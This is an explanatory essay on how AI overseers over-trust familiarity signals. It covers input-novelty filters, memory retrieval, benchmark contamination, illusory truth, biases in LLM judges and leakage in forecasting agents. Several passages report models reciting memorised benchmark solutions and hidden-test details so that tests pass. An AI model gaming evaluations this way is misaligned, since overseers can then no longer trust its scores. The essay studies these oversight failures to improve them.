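Distance² = Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

Here hᵢ is an activation for the new input, and μᵢ and σᵢ are that activation's mean and standard deviation over typical inputs. Suppose two activations average 4 and 1, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. An input with activations of 5 and 1.5 has a squared distance of 2, and one with 5 and 3 has a squared distance of 17. A cutoff of 9 would flag only the second input.

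How unusual a query is differs from how difficult it is. A riddle with one word changed may be difficult despite closely resembling the original, while an easy subtraction problem about an invented company may be unlike any typical query.

There is a good case for these filters because they can work before the model answers, and building one doesn't require grading thousands of answers. They also suit the most common kind of factual error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found that most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were unassociated errors, which a subject's popularity alone could detect well.

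### A memory system that decides how hard to search

*Evoking User Memory* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RF-Mem, a filter for assistants that keep records of their users. An assistant cannot read a user's whole history before every reply, so it searches for the relevant parts. RF-Mem takes the terms familiarity and recollection from psychology, but it measures familiarity by how similar the query is to the user's stored memories, not by the model's exposure to it during training.

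RF-Mem first finds the K memories most similar to the query and averages their similarity scores. If the average is above an upper cutoff, it passes those memories straight to the language model. If the average is below a lower cutoff, RF-Mem searches further. It sorts the memories it has found into clusters, blends each cluster's average with the query, and searches again with the blends for a limited number of rounds. Between the cutoffs, the choice depends on how evenly the scores s are spread:

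pᵢ = exp(λsᵢ) / Σ exp(λsⱼ)

RF-Mem then calculates the entropy of these shares. If λ is 10, scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.37, because one memory stands out. Three scores of 0.6 have the same average but an entropy of 1.10. With a cutoff between those values, RF-Mem would send the first query down the quick path and the second down the longer one.

Zhang and colleagues tested RF-Mem on simulated histories of three lengths. The table shows how often the assistant's reply fitted the user's preferences and the conversation.

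| Search method | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always quick | 59.1% | 52.6% | 45.2% |
| Always long | 62.1% | 52.9% | 45.4% |
| RF-Mem | 63.5% | 53.9% | 45.9% |

RF-Mem was the most accurate at every length, although its lead over the quick search shrank from 4.4 points to 0.7. It was also more accurate than giving the model the entire 32,000-token history (61.3%), and it used about a seventh of the text. It was only two to four milliseconds faster per query than always running the long search.

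A query that wrongly looks unfamiliar only gets a longer search, but the opposite mistake could be more serious. Suppose a user has mentioned Lisbon in ten messages but named the hotel there only in a separate message about a lost jacket. A question about the Lisbon hotel would closely match the ten messages, so the system might stop searching before it finds the one that names the hotel.

### A filter applied to 1,000 queries

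Misplaced trust in familiarity has more serious consequences when the overseer uses it to withhold answers. Suppose a model receives 1,000 queries, 600 familiar and 400 unfamiliar. It correctly answers 85% of the familiar ones and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. For simplicity, assume all familiar queries have the same high familiarity score and all unfamiliar ones the same low score.

| | Right | Wrong |
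|---|---|---|
| Familiar (accepted) | 510 | 90 |
| Unfamiliar (withheld) | 80 | 320 |

When a score has only two values, its AUROC is easy to calculate:

AUROC = ½ (1 + share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

= ½ (1 + 510/590 − 90/410) = 0.82

The filter raises the share of right answers among those that reach the user from 59% to 85%. It blocks 320 errors but also 80 right answers, so it is worth using whenever the harm from an error is more than a quarter of the benefit from a right answer. If the system fetched documents for only the 400 unfamiliar queries instead of withholding answers, and this raised accuracy on them to 70%, it would gain 200 right answers.

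But the AUROC of 0.82 comes entirely from the difference between the two groups. Every answer in the familiar group has the same score, so the AUROC within that group is 0.5. If the overseer raises the cutoff enough to remove any of the 90 errors, it will reject all 600 answers.

Suppose accuracy on familiar queries falls to 50%. The filter then passes 300 errors, and the AUROC drops to 0.65. The familiarity scores do not change, so an overseer who monitors only those scores will not notice the problem. The filter does as much good as before, because it still blocks 320 errors and loses 80 right answers. But the overseer may continue to trust the accepted answers, half of which are now wrong.

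### Changes that familiarity does not register

Several ordinary events could cause such a fall. Users might ask for details the model never learned about people it recognizes, as when Haiku named the wrong paper by Andrej Karpathy. They might submit altered versions of famous problems, to which many models give the original answers. Or the facts might change, as when a city the model recognizes elects a new mayor after the model was trained. Updating the model may not solve this. Fu and colleagues found that models often got worse at judging what they could answer after training on new facts.

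The filter can also become too strict. If users start pasting in their own companies' accounts, the names will be unfamiliar but the figures needed to answer will be in the prompt. If accuracy on the 400 unfamiliar queries then rises to 70%, the filter withholds 280 right answers to block 120 errors.

Training can raise familiarity without raising accuracy. Suppose a developer trains the model on news reports that mention the subjects of 100 previously unfamiliar queries but lack the facts that users want. Those queries now look familiar, but the model still answers only 20% of them correctly. The filter accepts 700 answers instead of 600, and 80 of the extra 100 are wrong, even though the increase may look like progress. People in the arithmetic experiments of Schunn and colleagues also mistook familiarity for knowing the answer after repeatedly seeing problems they had no chance to solve.

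| Situation | Errors passed | Right answers withheld | Accepted answers that are right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 80 | 85% | 0.82 |
| Familiar queries become harder | 300 | 80 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Unfamiliar queries become easier | 90 | 280 | 85% | 0.61 |
| 100 more queries look familiar | 170 | 60 | 76% | 0.74 |

### Trusting a model because it has seen the test

People also decide whether to trust a whole model by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of problems. They assume that a high score will carry over to new work. If the model was trained on the test problems, which researchers call contamination, the score may partly measure exposure. People who rely on that score then make the same mistake as with the familiarity filter, treating exposure as competence, but they apply it to everything the model does.

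Seeing a test item in training does not always raise a model's score on it. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work by Magar and Schwartz, who found that a model can memorize a test item without exploiting it. But contamination is hard to notice during training. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on data that overlaps with a benchmark lowers the loss and raises the benchmark score, just as a real improvement would.

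In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so OpenAI had another model check that its questions had not given too much away.

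Memory was especially useful because many of the tests were faulty. One required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. A competent programmer would probably fail that test, but a model that remembered the original fix could pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required. OpenAI does not attribute all 31 solutions to memory, but if memory did explain them all, it would account for 6.2 percentage points of the model's score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

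*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides a clearer case. It examined four base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers. In one programming problem, it reproduced the typo "examble".

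The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and reference answer without having them in its prompt. For ERNIE, 96% of the programming test HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had leaked. They then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the average over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Reported average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
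|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The new average is a lower bound, though, because a model might have solved a leaked problem without remembering it. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2 to 17.2, but only 19.9% of the problems could still earn points, so it solved about 86% of those. The leak test cannot show whether ERNIE is fairly good at such problems or had memorized many of those remaining problems without reciting them.

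The order of the questions can be evidence of exposure even when a model does not recite them. *Excess Separability* describes a method that compares the probability a model gives to the questions in their published order with the probabilities it gives to shuffled orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen it should not favor it, and would have a 1 in 100 chance of giving it a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles.

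### Claims that sound true because the overseer has heard them before

The person reading a model's answers can also rely too much on familiarity. People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Making Sense of Memory* recounts the original 1977 experiment, in which Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had people rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions two weeks apart. Repeated statements got higher ratings than new ones, whether or not they were true.

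Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a sign that some disappointing results had gone unpublished. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). If the ratings follow bell curves with equal spread, a repeated statement would outscore a new one about 60% of the time. The effect varied widely between studies, most of which were not preregistered.

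Whether knowledge protects people is disputed. According to *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), repetition raised belief even in statements that participants knew to be false. The researchers explained this with a model in which ease of processing can override knowledge. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) compares that model with one in which people use ease only if they fail to retrieve the relevant knowledge. For a false statement, the chance that someone calls it true is:

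Ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

F is the chance of relying on ease, K the chance of retrieving the relevant knowledge, and G the chance of guessing "true". For a statement that nearly everyone knows is false, K might be 0.9 and G 0.5. If repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2 and people rely on ease before trying to retrieve knowledge, the share who call the statement true rises from 5% to 24%. If they try to retrieve knowledge first, it rises only to 6%.

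Obviously false statements are therefore the best test of the two models. Both fitted older data about equally well once the researchers fixed a flaw in the knowledge-first model, but two new experiments with 324 people favored that model. That would reassure overseers who know a subject well. But people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and both models predict that repetition will affect them.

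The meta-analysis found that the effect depended on what people did when they first encountered a statement and on whether it came with a cue to its truth. According to the earlier work it reviews, asking people to rate a statement's accuracy at that point can reduce the effect. Labeling a claim "false" eliminated the effect in one study, while saying that fact-checkers disputed the claim had little impact. An overseer might therefore do better to judge each claim on first reading than to wait until it has appeared in several drafts.

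### Model judges and predictable text

Developers often use a language model to grade the answers of other models. Such a judge may prefer text it can easily predict. Researchers usually measure predictability by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is lower for more predictable text. A loss of 1.27 gives a perplexity of 3.6, and a loss of 1.64 gives 5.2. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies from 2024 that linked judges' biases to perplexity, likelihood or familiarity.

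*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) suggests that predictability is only part of the explanation. Judges comparing answers written in different languages tended to favor the more predictable one, but their preferences had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, which accounts for 9 to 16% of the variation. Even when the two answers were equally predictable, the judges' preferences depended on the language.

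Judges also tend to favor their own answers, which are predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own answers with other models' answers of similar perplexity, using a measure of self-preference on which 1 means no bias. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, the measure was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health questions. Predictability therefore cannot explain all of the bias in programming, and little bias remained in health. The measure was 1.88 for programming answers that the judges recognized as their own.

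An overseer who uses one model to judge another should be wary if both were trained on similar text. When the other model repeats a popular mistake, the judge may find it familiar too and approve it.

### Experts and familiar topics

Familiarity with a topic may not make a person's judgments more accurate either. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals to sort research ideas into four tiers. Each idea came from a published article, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the journal's tier. The experts also rated their familiarity with each topic from 1 to 5.

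Across 384 ratings, familiarity had a correlation of 0.013 with correctness (P = 0.795). A simple 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.11, which rules out a strong relationship on this task. However, the experts averaged only 36% correct, against 25% for guessing, and agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. Because success was mostly luck, familiarity could not have predicted much. A journal's tier is also an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, so the result does not show that familiarity is useless for judging questions with definite answers.

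### Familiar companies and remembered revenue

Investors sometimes test a model by asking it to forecast past events using only documents available at the time. The test is unfair if the model remembers what happened next. An overseer might guess that this risk is greatest for famous companies, and an October 2026 audit allows a partial check of that guess.

Rongtian Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, gave Qwen and DeepSeek models 48 tasks. In each, the model searched old company filings and predicted which of two companies' revenue would grow faster. Ye had separately asked the models for the later revenue figures without giving them any documents. Qwen's figure was within 5% of the truth in 49% of its replies, and DeepSeek's in 84%.

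Ye measured Qwen's familiarity with 19 companies by asking it for their stock symbols, names and industries. Familiarity had a correlation of 0.102 with recall of the companies' later revenue (95% interval roughly −0.37 to 0.53), and knowledge of their earlier revenue had a correlation of 0.362 (roughly −0.11 to 0.70). The audit is too small to establish that either relationship is weak or that one is stronger than the other.

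Recalling a figure is also different from using it. To look for signs of use, Ye compared searches when the models saw the companies' real names with searches when the names were hidden:

Allocation = (searches about A − searches about B) / (searches about A + searches about B)

Six searches about company A and four about company B give an allocation of 0.2. Revealing the companies' names shifted Qwen's early searches toward the more familiar one by 0.032, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.106. Three similar comparisons also had intervals that included zero. DeepSeek searched less about the company whose later revenue it recalled better, possibly because it had less need to search.

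Remembered facts may influence a model's final answer without noticeably changing its searches. When Ye put one company's later revenue in the prompt, the models' searches hardly changed, but the final choice moved toward that company in 17 of the 48 tasks and away from it in four. A fact in the prompt may affect a model differently from one in its memory. Still, the result suggests that an overseer should ask the model directly for the later figures and check its final answers, since neither a company's fame nor the model's searches would reliably reveal this influence.

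Hiding company names does not reliably prevent a model from recognizing the companies. Given three passages per company with the names removed, Qwen identified 66% of the companies and DeepSeek identified 79%.

### What other checks cost and what they catch

Overseers have alternatives to familiarity, which differ greatly in cost.

| Check | Main cost | Errors it catches well | Errors it can miss |
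|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness predictor | Marked answers for training, then very little per query | Errors like those in its training data | New kinds of error |
| Repeated sampling | Several full answers per query | Guesses that vary | The same wrong answer every time |
| Altered versions | Writing new problems and working out their answers | Recited solutions | Outdated or mistaken facts |
| Outside check | A search, a program to run, or an expert's time | Confident errors, whatever their cause | Errors in the source or test itself |

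Correctness predictors are the closest replacement for a familiarity filter, because they can also run before the model answers. They can help within the familiar group, where the filter in the worked example was no better than guessing. Suppose accuracy there has fallen to 50%, and a predictor flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Adding it to the filter would reduce the accepted wrong answers from 300 to 120 and the accepted right answers from 300 to 270, so 69% of accepted answers would be right.

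Gong and colleagues tested a related approach by training small models on thousands of research ideas labeled with their journals' tiers. The probabilities the trained models assigned to their own answers were a useful measure of confidence. The most confident tenth of answers were 94.6% correct on average across eight fields, but 82% correct in political science. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-nano cost about $10 per field, and classifying 100 ideas cost about one cent.

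Such a predictor can become outdated. Gong and colleagues trained a model on articles from 2015 to 2020, and it was 46.7% accurate on recent management articles. The same kind of model trained on newer articles was 58.3% accurate. The older model rated too many ideas as exceptional, apparently because standards had risen.

Repeated sampling needs no marked answers, but the cost grows with every sample. In the same study, sampling leading reasoning models eight times cost more than $10 per 100 ideas, over a thousand times as much as using the small fine-tuned model. Repeated sampling is also poor at exposing a consistent bias. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the management ideas in a single tier, although each of the four tiers contained a quarter of them. A model with such a bias can give consistent answers across samples and still be wrong most of the time. Repetition may also make a false claim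 more believable to a person who reads it in five samples.

Altered versions of a task can reveal recitation that repeated sampling would miss. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may come from the altered tasks being harder. Each altered task also needed an updated reference solution and tests, so the method is better suited to evaluating a model than to checking each answer it gives users.

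For more direct signs of exposure, the same researchers checked whether models' output included rules that appeared only in hidden tests. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output did on 9 of 63 tasks while it was solving them, and its predecessor's did on one. In a separate check, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a piece in the style of Bach. Each match needs a closer look because some of these rules could be reasonable guesses. Those vocal ranges, for example, are a standard part of music teaching.

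A good outside check can catch any kind of error. Such checks range from a quick search for a mayor's name to an expert review. To audit 138 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious problems in 59% of the tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too.

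An overseer can test whether a familiarity filter still works by checking a random sample of answers. In the worked example, suppose the overseer can mark answers reliably and checks 100 of the 600 accepted ones. If accuracy is still 85%, the sample will usually contain between 78 and 92 right answers. If accuracy has fallen to 50%, it will usually contain between 40 and 60, so the sample would reveal the drop even though the familiarity scores are unchanged. Checking a sample of the withheld answers would show whether the filter had begun rejecting correct ones.
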